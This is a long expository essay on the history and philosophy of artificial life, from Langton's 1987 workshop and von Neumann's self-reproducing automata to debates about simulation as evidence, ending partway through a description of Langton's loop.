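# Artificial life since Langton: the study of life as it could be and its bearing on AI safety

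## How artificial life became a field, and what became of it

Artificial life, or ALife, is the study of life by building systems, in software, hardware or chemistry, that show lifelike behaviour. Its researchers write programs that copy themselves and mutate, simulate flocks and ant colonies, breed robots by artificial selection and try to assemble cells from chemicals. Most biologists, by contrast, study life by taking living things apart. The field bears on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because its researchers have decades of experience with evolving programs whose behaviour nobody wrote by hand.

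Artificial life became a field in September 1987, when Christopher Langton, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, brought 160 computer scientists, biologists, physicists and anthropologists to the laboratory for a five-day workshop. The sponsors were the laboratory's Center for Nonlinear Studies, Apple Computer and the Santa Fe Institute, a nearby private centre for research on complex systems. Langton gave his reasons in the preface to the proceedings, reprinted in jsr's *An Artificial Life Anthology* (2026), a personal online collection of sources. For years he had used libraries, bookshops and computer searches to look for work on modelling living things. He kept finding it by accident, often in obscure journals, and the people doing it worked in isolation from one another. His remedy was an annotated bibliography near the end of the 1989 proceedings, which runs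 to 58 pages according to the page numbers in dblp's *ALIFE 1987*, a listing of the volume's contents.

Langton also reported a shared outlook. The participants wanted to build from the bottom up, specifying the parts and then seeing what they do together. Control should be local, so that each part reacts to its neighbours and no central program gives orders. The rules should be simple, and the interesting behaviour should emerge from them without being written in beforehand. They also wanted to simulate populations, where earlier modellers had often simulated a single individual. Langton conceded that none of those present could have put this into words at the time, so the consensus is to some extent his own later construction. The volume is also more mixed than his list. Richard Dawkins wrote on the evolution of evolvability, K. Eric Drexler on nanomachines, and the roboticist Hans Moravec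 on human culture as a "genetic takeover". Langton's broader claim could unite these topics. He held that lifelike artificial systems deserve study in their own right, whether or not life on Earth works the same way. He called the subject "life as it could be", meaning the whole range of possible life, of which life on Earth is one instance.

### Von Neumann, Conway and Holland

Little of the work presented in 1987 was new. Dorin and Stepney (2024), in *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?*, date most of what the workshop drew together to the 1950s through the 1980s. The oldest part began in the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann asked what kind of logical organisation would be enough for a machine to reproduce itself. He wanted the logic of reproduction, separate from its chemistry, and his colleague Stanislaw Ulam suggested looking for it in a cellular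 automaton. This is a grid of cells that all update in step, using a shared table that gives each cell's next state from its current state and its neighbours' states. Von Neumann designed a self-reproducing pattern for a grid with 29 possible states per cell but died before finishing it, and Arthur Burks completed and published it. In *Artificial Life*, his chapter in the proceedings, Langton saw the field's whole method in this work, since one had only to replace "self-reproduction" in von Neumann's question with any other biological phenomenon.

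The best-known cellular automaton, the British mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, is much simpler. Martin Gardner presented it in his *Scientific American* column of October 1970. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. Under the rules given in *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence*, a live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies, and a dead cell with exactly three comes alive. In a horizontal row of three live cells, the middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The dead cells directly above and below the middle have three each and come alive, so the row becomes vertical. One step later it is horizontal again. Some larger patterns travel across the grid or emit a stream of other patterns. With enough room and time, patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation that an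 ordinary computer can, although the full rule table covers only 512 arrangements of a cell and its neighbours.

The field took evolution, which Conway's game lacks, from John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who set out the genetic algorithm in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975). Suppose an engineer wants a simulated robot that walks. A string of numbers, the genome, sets the lengths of the robot's limbs and the timing of its joints. The program starts with a hundred random genomes, builds the robot that each one describes and measures how far it walks in ten seconds. The experimenter chooses this measure, called the fitness function, and it determines which genomes get copied. The program copies the genomes of the best walkers, splices pieces of different genomes together and makes random changes, called mutations, to a few of the numbers. It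 then repeats the cycle with the new hundred genomes. After enough rounds the robots usually walk, even if the engineer has no idea how to design a walking robot.

The search can also get stuck. In *perpetual novelty*, his report on an early ALife conference, Kevin Kelly retold how the computer scientist David Jefferson's simulated ants became too specialised to their first maze. They could reach a better general strategy only by first performing worse, and selection does not copy worse performers. Another complaint is about the score itself, since nobody writes one in nature. The manuscript of *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms*, as quoted by one of the paper's reviewers, calls definitions of fitness in such experiments "usually biologically meaningless", because the programs compete for memory or at arithmetic. Some ALife researchers accepted this objection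 and removed the fitness function altogether, most famously in Tierra, a world of digital organisms in which whatever copies itself best spreads.

All of this is software, or soft ALife. Researchers call work with robots and other hardware hard ALife, and work with chemistry wet ALife, a division that *Life's Mechanism* lays out. Hard ALife has its own roots in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. W. Grey Walter, who belonged to that field, built robotic "tortoises" around 1950, and *The past, present, and future of artificial life* counts them among the early examples of adaptive robotics. Wet ALife now consists largely of attempts to build synthetic cells, the subject of *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life*. Most of the disputes that concern AI come from soft ALife.

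### Workshops, a journal, a society

The second workshop met in Santa Fe from 5 to 9 February 1990. Larry Yaeger's *Artificial Life II Conference Report* (1990) counts about 340 scientists, more than twice the attendance of 1987, and "quite a number of journalists" where there had been few. Yaeger, who worked in Apple's Vivarium Program, which built simulated ecologies, had attended both meetings. The 1987 speakers had mostly taught one another the basics of their disciplines, but in 1990 many of them went straight to their results. The talks progressed from simulated physics through chemistry and evolution to societies and cultures. Some results were modest. Steen Rasmussen of Los Alamos let computer instructions mutate and compete under limits on energy, but he never got self-sustaining organisms out of a raw soup of them. He got waves in which one instruction after another dominated, but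 only from starting conditions he had arranged by hand.

The field's early ambitions were large. In the proceedings of that workshop, published in 1991, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and his co-author Alletta Belin predicted a new class of organisms within fifty to a hundred years, or between 2041 and 2091. People would design the first of them, and the organisms would then reproduce and evolve into something else. At the fourth conference, in the summer of 1994, the biologist Thomas Ray proposed both a plan to preserve the diversity of Costa Rican rain forests and the release of his program Tierra onto the internet, where it could breed diverse digital species. He regarded the two proposals as complementary. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, took the pairing as a sign of how far these researchers were redefining nature.

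Between those two meetings the field acquired most of its institutions. A third workshop followed in Santa Fe in 1992, and the journalist Steven Levy's *Artificial Life* (1992) brought the subject to general readers. MIT Press launched the journal *Artificial Life* in the winter of 1993/94, with Langton as founding editor. The Santa Fe Institute sponsored workshops, gave researchers a place to work, and lent its name to the series that published the proceedings. A European conference series developed alongside the American one. Langton left research in the late 1990s, but the journal and the conferences continued. The International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL) now supports the main conference.

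### The quarrel with symbolic AI

Many of those who came in 1987 were dissatisfied with artificial intelligence. Most AI research was symbolic: programmers wrote down facts and rules, and a central program reasoned over them one step at a time. Langton complained that AI researchers, after "an initial flirt with neural nets", had committed themselves to serial programs that bore no demonstrable relation to the way brains produce intelligence. He wanted ongoing behaviour rather than the solutions AI researchers sought, and he thought ALife had the easier start because biologists already knew many of the mechanisms by which living things behave. Living things consist of millions of parts that act at the same time, and he doubted that a model of them would work unless its parts did the same.

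This attracted Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, among others. In *(A)Life as It Could Be* (2024), a retrospective in the field's journal, he recalls that he had nothing to present in 1987 but scraped together the money to attend. At Los Alamos he found a whole field of people who shared some of his misgivings about classical AI and his belief that computer simulation could be used to explore a more biological view of cognition. His memoir is good evidence about motives, but not about influence.

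In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* (2024), Inman Harvey, a pioneer of evolutionary robotics, divides technical work on AI into a symbolic camp and a cybernetic or ALife-inspired one. He credits the second with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks behind current AI. Langton was right that hand-written rules would give way to large parallel systems, but Harvey's second camp is very wide. The people who built deep learning came mainly from neural-network research, which had its own history, and they trained their networks toward a fixed numerical target. That is closer to the search for solutions that Langton objected to than to his own programme. ALife and deep learning are more fairly described as both descending from cybernetics.

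Harvey also argued that AI developers have built tools, which have no motivations of their own, so the blame for any existential risk may lie entirely with the people who use them; the robots "could not care less". Artificial life, his own field, gives a reason to doubt this. The programs in an evolving population have no motivations either, but they can still spread in ways their designer did not intend, because selection needs only copying, variation and differences in success. Whether anything similar holds for AI systems depends on how people copy and select them, which Harvey's distinction between tools and agents does not settle.

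### An anthropologist at the Santa Fe Institute

The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich did fieldwork among ALife researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in the early 1990s. His Stanford dissertation, *Anthropology Inside and Outside the Looking-Glass Worlds of Artificial Life* (1995), describes a group of mostly biologists, computer scientists and physicists. They claimed that life is a property of the formal organisation of matter, and that it therefore made sense to model life in a computer. His later book, *Silicon Second Nature*, portrays scientists who regarded self-replicating programs, including computer viruses, as new forms of life.

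According to Times Higher Education's *Scientists who need to get ALife*, his thesis is that the researchers' understandings of gender, kinship, race, economics and cosmology shaped the worlds they built. The founders supplied plenty of evidence for it. When a reporter asked Langton how he would feel about his children living in an era full of artificial life, he asked which children the reporter meant, the biological ones or the "artifactual children of my mind", a phrase he took from Moravec. Researchers noticed such influences themselves. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller's *A-Life as Theoretical Biology* (1995) opens with a parody in which biological adaptation is a "dark continent" awaiting its explorers, and Miller then observes that this romantic, colonialist view seems implicit in much ALife research.

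Every scientist comes from some culture, so as a general claim the thesis is hard to dispute and therefore not very informative. It becomes more serious when an assumption enters the code. A modeller who makes programs compete for scarce processor time has built a particular economy into the simulated world before any organism runs. If ruthless competition then appears, it is evidence about that economy and much weaker evidence about life in general. To press the objection against a given experiment, one would have to change the assumption, rerun the model and see whether the result still appears. Anyone with the code can run this test, which isn't possible for most targets of cultural criticism.

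It is also unclear how well one institute represents the field. Lars Risan's *Artificial Life* (1997) is a similar study of the ALife group at the University of Sussex in England. Readers doubted its generalisations, so when revising it Risan tied some sentences of the type "an ALifer said" to a particular, though anonymous, person. A member of the group wrote in the foreword, "I come from a small tribe of Artificial Life researchers".

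### Why its prominence fell

Ten years after Levy's book, the mood had changed. *The death of artificial life*, a blog post from about 2002, said that the field had made substantial scientific progress but that its more ambitious ideas had retreated into philosophy and the field itself had become marginal. This is one person's impression, unsupported by any count of papers or grants, but there are reasons to think it was roughly right.

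The claim that drew journalists to ALife, that some of its systems could be alive, was of little use to biologists. Miller argued for ALife as a branch of theoretical biology, and he held that the debate over this claim, known as strong artificial life, was irrelevant to the field's value there. Readers who came for that idea found models instead. Biology was also moving quickly. Most ALife systems map genes to traits simply and generally, while geneticists kept finding that such mappings leave out much of what matters. For instance, most of the evolutionary innovation that separates marsupials from placental mammals turned out to be in DNA that doesn't code for protein.

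Success also had drawbacks for the field. Engineers adopted genetic algorithms as one optimisation method among others, and film and game animators adopted the flocking rules that Craig Reynolds had published in 1987. Neither group needed to call its work artificial life, so the field got little credit for what worked and was left with the questions that were still unanswered.

### Into the machine-learning laboratories

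Some researchers later moved from artificial life to AI laboratories through neuroevolution, in which a genetic algorithm designs or trains a neural network. A tutorial at ALIFE 2024 describes neuroevolution as a growing area of both machine learning and artificial life since the 1990s, useful mainly when nobody knows the right outputs to train an agent on. Kenneth Stanley, who made his name in the field, and his student Joel Lehman presented novelty search at the ALife conference in 2008. The algorithm rewards a candidate for differing from earlier ones and ignores its distance from any goal. Both men went on to work at Uber's AI laboratory and then at OpenAI, as did Jeff Clune, who had trained in digital evolution.

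They took the methods with them. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model propose the mutations in an evolving population of programs. Older systems changed code at random and mostly broke it, whereas a language model makes changes that a programmer might make. At Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, Akiba and colleagues applied evolution to the language models themselves. Their population consisted of recipes for merging existing models, and a search selected the recipes that produced the best merged model. That search used a score and a fixed task, as Holland's algorithm did in 1975.

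Ideas moved more slowly from machine learning into ALife. In *From Text to Life*, Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) called the adoption of language models within ALife "relatively reserved" and set out what each field could offer the other. Their affiliations show how much the two fields had come to overlap: the IT University in Denmark, the French institute Inria, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and two companies, Aleph Alpha and Cognizant. The machine-learning laboratories wanted evolution as a search method, and the idea of a search that never stops finding new things. They were less interested in what life is, which remained a question for the ALife conferences.

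### The field in 2026

Those conferences continue. The 27th met in Waterloo, Ontario, from 17 to 21 August 2026, under the theme "Living and Lifelike Complex Adaptive Systems". It shared a convention with an applied-mathematics conference, and participants could attend the sessions of both. The organisers of ALIFE 2026 define their subject as "the study of the synthesis and simulation of living and lifelike systems". This definition adds the word "lifelike" to the subtitle of the 1987 workshop, which allows researchers to take part without claiming that anything in the computer is alive.

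Parts of the programme dealt openly with the field's position. One workshop, *Artificial Life in the Wild* (2026), was meant to discuss what happens to artificial life outside simulators, in soils, oceans, cities and "other people's problems". A special session, *Artificial Life as Experimental Philosophy* (2026), started from the disappointment that philosophers have not engaged with ALife as one of them, Daniel Dennett, foresaw. He had seen it as a way to make thought experiments testable, because the author of a simulation must spell out every assumption.

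Beer remembers the early field as "more Burning Man than Royal Society". By 2026 it had become at least somewhat more like the Royal Society. ISAL (2026) chooses award winners through sub-committees, runs a workshop on ALife education, and has announced that the 2027 conference will be in Prague. The field is also losing its founding generation. Harvey, who commented on Beer's retrospective in the same issue of the journal, died on 5 June 2026, and Nehaniv, Lewis, Nichele and colleagues' *ALIFE 2026* (2026), the proceedings of the Waterloo conference, is dedicated to him.

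Langton's 1989 chapter opened by announcing that technology stood "on the verge" of creating living artifacts. In the overview *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, the computer scientist Susan Stepney reduced several definitions of life to a list of engineering requirements and checked existing systems against it. Stepney (2025) reports that no virtual system has yet met all the requirements, though researchers have made significant progress on individual mechanisms and have arguably built systems that are partially alive.

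## Life as it could be: studying life by building it

The lack of a fully living virtual system matters because Langton justified artificial life as a source of further examples of life. He argued that all the life biologists can study shares a carbon-based chemistry and a common ancestor on Earth, and that nobody can derive general principles from a single example. Organisms from other planets would help but are unlikely to turn up soon, so he concluded that biologists who want general principles must make other forms of life themselves.

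Life on Earth is a single example, so a biologist who has seen only that can't easily tell which of its features are essential to life and which are accidental. Nearly all organisms use the same genetic code, for instance. Perhaps any living thing would need a very similar code, or perhaps an early ancestor happened to have this one and everything since has inherited it. Kevin Kelly's *perpetual novelty* gives another reason to study life by building it, which is that practical and moral limits stop scientists from altering a few parameters of natural life to see what changes.

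Langton modeled the study of artificial life on chemistry. Chemists learned much about natural compounds by making compounds not found in nature, and some of these proved useful in industry. He expected a synthetic biology to bring the same two benefits, and he wanted to do most of it on computers. Making life from organic chemicals might deserve a Nobel prize, he wrote, but it would reveal little more about the space of possible life. His candidates for life were the populations of "informational molecules" that a computer could support. He did not think the computer itself would be alive, or that life is a computation.

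### Behaviour without a controller

*A Dynamical Pattern* (Langton, 1996) describes the difference between artificial life (ALife) and artificial intelligence as one of practice more than principle. AI researchers started with human beings, the most complex case available. Early success at chess misled them, because recognising a friend's face or catching a ball turned out to be much harder for a computer. ALife researchers started with cells, insects and ant colonies, which also suited Langton's preference for ongoing behaviour over solutions, since an ant colony, unlike a chess program, has no final answer to output.

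He also used the colony as an example of local control. Each ant reacts to the ants and the ground around it, and the colony as a whole behaves in a way he called close to intelligent. He compared this with water, whose flow is described by the Navier-Stokes equations but comes from molecules colliding, none of which solves the equations. He thought symbolic AI researchers were looking for equations of intelligence when they should have been programming the local interactions that produce it, and he doubted that workable equations existed. Control has to be local only in the model, since an ordinary computer with one central processor can update simulated ants one after another.

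A researcher who works from the bottom up usually can't predict what the system will do. Langton supported this claim with Alan Turing's halting problem. Suppose a program H could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop. Then another program, D, could take the text of any program and use H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If H's output is yes, D runs forever; if it is no, D stops. If D were given its own text, it would stop exactly when H's output was that it wouldn't, so H cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. Langton concluded that for some machines there is "no recourse but to run them".

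The theorem supports him less directly than he implied. It shows that no single method can predict every program, but a particular program may still be easy to predict. It also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. In practice, ALife researchers have trouble predicting many simulations because the quickest known way to find step 10,000 is to compute the 9,999 steps before it. The philosopher Mark Bedau later based his definition of weak emergence on this lack of a shortcut. Developers of large neural networks similarly learn most of what their models do by testing them.

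Nobody has a general procedure for working out a program's behaviour from its text, or for writing a program that will produce a desired behaviour. Langton thought the only way to find such a program was trial and error, of which evolution is one form.

### Does a built system count as another example?

Langton's premise that biology has only one example is true only of life's origin and the features all living things share. Other questions have larger samples. Eyes, for example, have evolved independently in many lineages, so biologists have many cases for studying the conditions under which eyes evolve.

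The premise that general principles need several examples is weaker, and Langton's favourite success story counts against it. Von Neumann concluded in the 1940s that a self-reproducing machine must use its own description both as instructions to carry out and as data to copy. Watson and Crick's work on DNA later showed that cells use DNA in both ways. Langton presented this as proof that one can learn about real biology by studying something else, and it is good evidence for that. But von Neumann had no second example of life. He reasoned about what self-reproduction requires, and biologists could then check his conclusion against the one example they had.

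The most serious problem is the last step, in which the researcher makes new instances. Silverman and Bullock (2004), in *Empiricism in Artificial Life*, pointed out that "artificial" has two meanings. Lamplight is artificial but is still real light, because physicists have a theory of light that covers both lamps and the sun. Studying lamps therefore adds to the known cases of light. An artificial lime flavouring may taste exactly like lime but contain none, so studying it teaches us about imitation. Langton needs digital organisms to be real cases of life, in the way that lamplight is real light.

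Artificial data are common in laboratories. Neuroscientists use magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt a small area of a healthy volunteer's brain, in effect causing a temporary stroke, and use the results alongside records of real brain damage. Others stimulate slices of rat brain in a dish. In both cases, Silverman and Bullock observed, the experimenter begins with something that everyone accepts as a brain, then argues that the preparation has not spoiled it. An ALife researcher cannot make the same argument, because the researcher begins with an unprogrammed computer and everything lifelike about the system comes from the preparation.

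A cloned sheep would pass this test, since it starts from living cells, but it is no use to Langton because it belongs to the family of life that biologists already have. His comparison with chemistry looks doubtful for software, because a chemist who makes a new compound uses real atoms and can't decide how they will behave, whereas a programmer writes the physics of the simulated world as well as its inhabitants. By the same reasoning, Langton dismissed test-tube life too quickly. A cell built from simple chemicals would be less exotic than a digital organism but a far less doubtful example of life.

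One way out is a theory of life that covers both organisms and programs, as the theory of light covers both lamps and the sun. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, had tried this for intelligence. They proposed that any system able to manipulate symbols in the right way has what intelligence requires, which would put brains and suitably programmed computers in one class. Silverman and Bullock sketched a parallel theory from Langton's suggestion that in living systems the dynamics of information has gained control over the dynamics of energy. If this is what life is, a computer with the right program could be alive. Silverman and Bullock didn't endorse the theory, and it would make Langton's approach circular, because he wanted more examples to discover what life in general is, but he can't count a program as an example until he knows.

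Bedau suggested a more modest aim at a workshop in Prague in September 2001, whose participants published their views in *The View from Elsewhere* (Wheeler, Bullock and colleagues). He wanted to know why the hallmarks of living things, among them complex, adaptive organisation at every level, occur together. He thought simulations were one of the few practical ways to test possible explanations. A simulation can do this without being alive, just as a model of a storm can help a meteorologist without being a real storm.

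### "Fact-free science"

Some biologists doubted that the field was explaining anything in nature. In *From Complexity to Perplexity*, an article for *Scientific American*, Horgan (1995) quoted the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith calling artificial life "basically a fact-free science". Maynard Smith had twice spent a week at the Santa Fe Institute. He said that on his last visit he was the only person who mentioned a fact, and that the others thought it in rather bad taste.

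His complaint makes more sense as one about checking than about abstraction itself. He can't have been objecting to abstraction, because he had pioneered the use of mathematics in biology. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped to found the institute, told Horgan that many modellers there suffered from a "reminiscence syndrome". When a simulation looked like some biological or physical phenomenon, they at once treated it as a decent model, though usually it shared only a few accidental features with the phenomenon. Stuart Kauffman, a leading ALife researcher and a former student of Maynard Smith, partly agreed. He said that at some point he could no longer tell where talk about the world ended and "really neat computer games" began.

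Horgan went further and accused the whole field of wrongly inferring that, because simple rules produce complicated patterns in computers, simple rules must lie behind many of the complicated patterns in the world. He thought a 1994 paper by Naomi Oreskes and colleagues in *Science* had refuted this. The paper made a broader argument that nobody can prove a numerical model of a natural system true, because knowledge of the system is always incomplete. That applies to a model of groundwater as much as to a digital ecology, so it is not a particular objection to artificial life. The inference is faulty because even if simple rules can produce a pattern, something else may have produced it in nature. Langton had been more careful than Horgan's version suggests. He described simple causes of complex life as an "exciting possibility" and recommended building simple systems because working backwards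 from behaviour to its cause is so hard.

The field did have facts that other people could check, but they were facts about programs. Langton and his colleague Norman Packard had claimed that cellular automata are best at storing and processing information in a narrow range between rigid order and chaos. James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell, also at Santa Fe, investigated the claim themselves and did not find support for it. Mitchell complained that its defenders then kept changing their definition. Even a favourable result would have applied only to cellular automata, and only biologists could find out whether living things sit in the same range.

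When Horgan asked about rigour, Langton replied that science might become more "poetic", which concedes more of the objection than it answers. He gave a better reply in *A Dynamical Pattern*, where he acknowledged that many biologists would say he was only simulating evolution, but answered that the evolving entities "are made of different stuff, but the process is identical". This argument has considerable merit, because selection needs only copying, variation and differences in success. A simulated fire burns nothing, but selection really does take place among programs that copy themselves with errors.

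Langton limited the claim, however, to worlds with implicit selection, such as Tierra, which have no fitness function and in which each organism's environment consists mostly of other organisms. He called such a world "nature under glass". He excluded ordinary genetic algorithms because their fitness functions make them closer to sheep breeding than to nature.

The reply still supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. Heat spreading through a metal bar and ink spreading through still water follow the same equation, but nobody can learn the speed of one by timing the other, because the speed depends on the material. The material also affects the outcome of evolution, because it determines how a mutation changes an organism, how often a change is fatal and what organisms compete for. Biologists can therefore use a computer population to learn what selection is able to do, but they also need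 other evidence to learn what it did to fish.

### Thought experiments that have to be run

Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000) propose in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* that computer populations may be a way of reasoning about nature, even if they do not supply observations of it. A classic thought experiment is transparent. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier bodies fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, yet the pair is heavier than either stone and should fall faster than both. The reader sees the contradiction and where it comes from. A simulation is opaque because its results follow from its premises, but not obviously. The programmer has to run it to find out what happens, and may then need many further runs, changing one assumption each time, to find out why.

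A simulation returns the assumptions its builders put in, but on this view that is not a flaw, because every valid argument does the same. A simulation is useful when people did not know what their assumptions implied. Bedau argued in Prague that verbal theories often sound plausible until someone tries to make them concrete enough to simulate.

Michael Wheeler, a philosopher at the same workshop, objected to calling computer models thought experiments. He said that thought experiments take place in the imagination, and that if computer models qualify because they explore what is possible, so do the equations of theoretical biology. His definition matches the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), which describes them as "devices of the imagination". Wheeler preferred to treat ALife simulations as relatives of mathematical models, with the advantage that they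 don't need assumptions made only to keep the mathematics manageable, such as infinite populations and random mating. Other philosophers care less about the distinction. In *The computational philosophy*, Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021) argued that philosophers should use simulations for many of the same reasons they use thought experiments, and that simulations are better for some purposes.

The label makes little difference to the evidence, since neither an equation nor a thought experiment is an observation of nature. The opacity of simulations matters more. Anyone can check Galileo's reasoning in a minute, but accepting a simulation's result means trusting that the code contains no mistakes and that the programmer did not adjust it until it gave a pleasing result. Anil Seth, another participant in Prague, reported that ecologists call this second danger "what-you-want-is-what-you-get".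 A model with many free settings can usually produce the expected behaviour under some combination of them. A result deserves more confidence if it still holds when other people change the settings.

Even a sound result may interest nobody outside the field. Jason Noble described simulations in which speakers evolve a way to turn private meanings into public signals, and hearers evolve a way to turn them back. By 2001 such work had established that matching codes can arise under the right conditions. Noble looked through recent linguistics textbooks and introductory courses and found no mention of this work. Most linguists had taken the existence of such codes for granted and were studying actual languages.

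### Running evolution again

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked in *Wonderful Life* (1989) what would happen if the history of life started over from the same beginning. He suspected utterly different creatures would appear. Fossils can't settle this because they record only one run. Suppose some trait has a probability p of evolving in any run, and every value of p seems equally likely beforehand. If the trait evolved in the one run we have, p has a 95 per cent chance of lying between about 0.16 and 0.99, which excludes almost nothing. For a trait such as intelligence, that one run is even weaker evidence, because only intelligent creatures can ask the question, and they will find that intelligence evolved in their own past however small p is.

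Bedau (1998), in *Philosophical Content and Method of Artificial Life*, saw a chance here to replace Gould's imagined replay with a computational one. A researcher would start a hundred populations from the same digital ancestor, vary only the random numbers that decide the mutations, and count how often the trait appears. If it appeared in 90 runs, the same calculation would put p between about 0.83 and 0.94. But this estimate applies only to the simulated world, and more runs would only make it more precise for that world.

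Silverman and Bullock illustrated the danger with a story from the mathematician John Casti. An underdog had won the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football, and Casti wondered whether it had been lucky. He had a computer football game play the match many times, controlling both sides. The underdog won more often than it lost, so he concluded that its victory was not due to luck. But the programmers might have known the real result and tuned the game to match it, and they had certainly seen other matches, so Casti may have measured their opinions of the two teams.

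A simulated replay of evolution can still answer some questions about natural life. Experiments with the digital organisms of Avida, for example, have refuted the claim that mutation and selection could never build a complex function out of simpler ones. A single population that did so was enough, because the claim covered any population with mutation and selection, including digital ones. Similarly, digital populations that kept converging on one outcome would refute the claim that evolution of any kind must turn out differently each time, but they would not show that a second Earth would have vertebrates.

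For claims about Earth, the simulation is more useful as a source of hypotheses. The researcher can change the mutation rate or population size, see which changes make the runs diverge, and then look for the same effect in organisms. Microbes allow a limited version of Gould's replay. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor and kept them under identical conditions. After more than 30,000 generations, only one of them evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen.

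## Self-reproducing patterns and programs

Lenski's bacteria and the digital organisms of Avida could already reproduce when the experiments on them began. Von Neumann had asked what a machine needs in order to reproduce. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, because it must contain a plan of each part and the equipment to carry it out. This suggested that machines that build machines should produce simpler and simpler ones, yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and their distant descendants are often more complicated. Von Neumann suspected that a machine needed a certain number of parts to build its equal or something better, and that machines with fewer parts could build only simpler ones. He had no good estimate of the number but thought it was in the millions.

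### Copying that does not count

Some things copy themselves without such machinery. A crystal in a saturated solution extends its own pattern of atoms, and von Neumann admitted that it reproduces itself under any naive definition. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, he excluded crystals by also requiring that a self-reproducer be able to undergo mutations that its offspring inherit.

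Cellular automata make the problem worse, because the designer writes the laws of the grid. The slides *von Neumann and Complexity* include an example from Arthur Burks, who finished von Neumann's design. Each cell has two states, and a cell enters state one as soon as any neighbour is in that state. A single cell in state one then "reproduces" across the whole grid.

*Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata* (Langton, 1984) describes a rule that produces copies of patterns on a grid. A cell will be on at the next step if an odd number of the five cells made up of itself and its four neighbours are on now, and otherwise it will be off. A single cell that is on becomes five separate cells after two steps. A larger pattern becomes five separate copies of itself after 4, 8 or 16 steps, depending on its size. The pattern contributes nothing to this, since the rule would copy any other pattern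 just as well.

To solve this problem, Burks required that a self-reproducer also be a Turing machine, able to carry out any computation. Others required universal construction, the ability to build any machine from its description. Langton objected that no known organism is a universal constructor, and that the first self-copying molecules almost certainly weren't either. He proposed a looser test, in which the parent must direct the building of the copy and use its stored information in the two ways that von Neumann had identified.

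### A constructor, a copier and a controller

Von Neumann's first design was a physical machine. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes it as floating on a lake among an unlimited supply of loose parts: switches, delays, girders, sensors, and elements that move, cut and fuse other elements. The machine picks out the parts it needs. It carries a tape made of girders joined in a zigzag, where a girder sticking out at a joint stands for a one and a bare joint stands for a zero.

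The machine has three parts. The constructor, A, reads the description of any machine and builds that machine. The copier, B, duplicates a description without following its instructions. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order. The description of a machine X is written φ(X). When the tape holds φ(X), C first has B duplicate it. C then has A build X by following one copy, attaches the other copy to X and releases the result, X + φ(X).

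Now let X be A + B + C. The parent, (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), produces a copy of itself, including the description, and the copy can do the same. This isn't circular, because A, B and C work for any X, so the designer can finish all three before choosing which machine to describe on the tape.

Without the copier, the first offspring would have no tape and could not reproduce. The description on the tape can't include the tape itself, because it would then have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, without end. B avoids this by copying the tape as plain data, regardless of what the symbols mean. Von Neumann also considered a machine that would examine its own body and copy that directly, but a tape is easier to copy because it is a single line. The parts of a body connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones the machine has already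 recorded.

In living cells, ribosomes act as the constructor, building proteins from an RNA copy of the genetic text, and the enzyme DNA polymerase acts as the copier. In a passage that opens *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, the biologist Sydney Brenner wrote that chromosomes hold only a description of the builder, and that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger was therefore wrong to describe them in 1944 as "architect's plan and builder's craft in one". The match with von Neumann's machine is imperfect, because a daughter cell gets its membrane and its first ribosomes directly from its mother, whereas A builds the whole offspring from loose parts.

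Separating the description from the machine also allows evolution. Suppose the machine carries an extra device, D, that plays no part in reproduction. A random change to the part of the tape that describes D gives the offspring a different device, D′, which they pass on. A change to the description of A, B or C will usually make the offspring sterile. Damage to the parent's own D does not change the tape, so later generations do not inherit the damage.

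### From 29 states to a loop

Burks thought the moving parts of the lake model caused complications and explained little about logic or chemistry. In the cellular version nothing moves, and the machine is a pattern of cell states. Von Neumann used 29 states. Sixteen are for one-way wires, which come in two types and four directions, each with or without a pulse. Four are for junctions, one is blank, and eight are transitional states that a blank cell passes through as incoming pulses turn it into a wire or a junction. Pulses can also turn wires and junctions back into blank cells. To reproduce, the machine extends an arm into an area of blank cells and sends pulses along it that build the offspring cell by cell.

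In his doctoral research at the University of Michigan, Edgar Codd reduced von Neumann's 29 states to eight. His machine was still as complex as a digital computer, and in 1984 Langton knew of no simulation of either design. Pesavento later described an implementation of the older design in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

Langton made his machine small by giving up universal construction. He kept Codd's wires, which are lines of cells in state 1 inside a sheath of cells in state 2. A signal is a pair of states, such as 7 followed by 0, that moves along the wire one cell per step. Langton bent a wire into a square ring, so that a short program could circulate in it and the machine needed no tape or reading arm. The loop uses eight states, numbered 0 to 7. It has 86 non-blank cells and fits in a rectangle of 10 by 15. Its program is six "7 0" signals followed by two "4 0" signals,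 and it runs as follows:

1. At the junction where a short arm leaves the ring, each signal splits in two. One copy continues round the ring and the other goes down the arm.
2. Each "7 0" that reaches the tip makes the arm one cell longer, and the two "4 0" signals together turn it left. One circuit of the program therefore builds one side and one corner.
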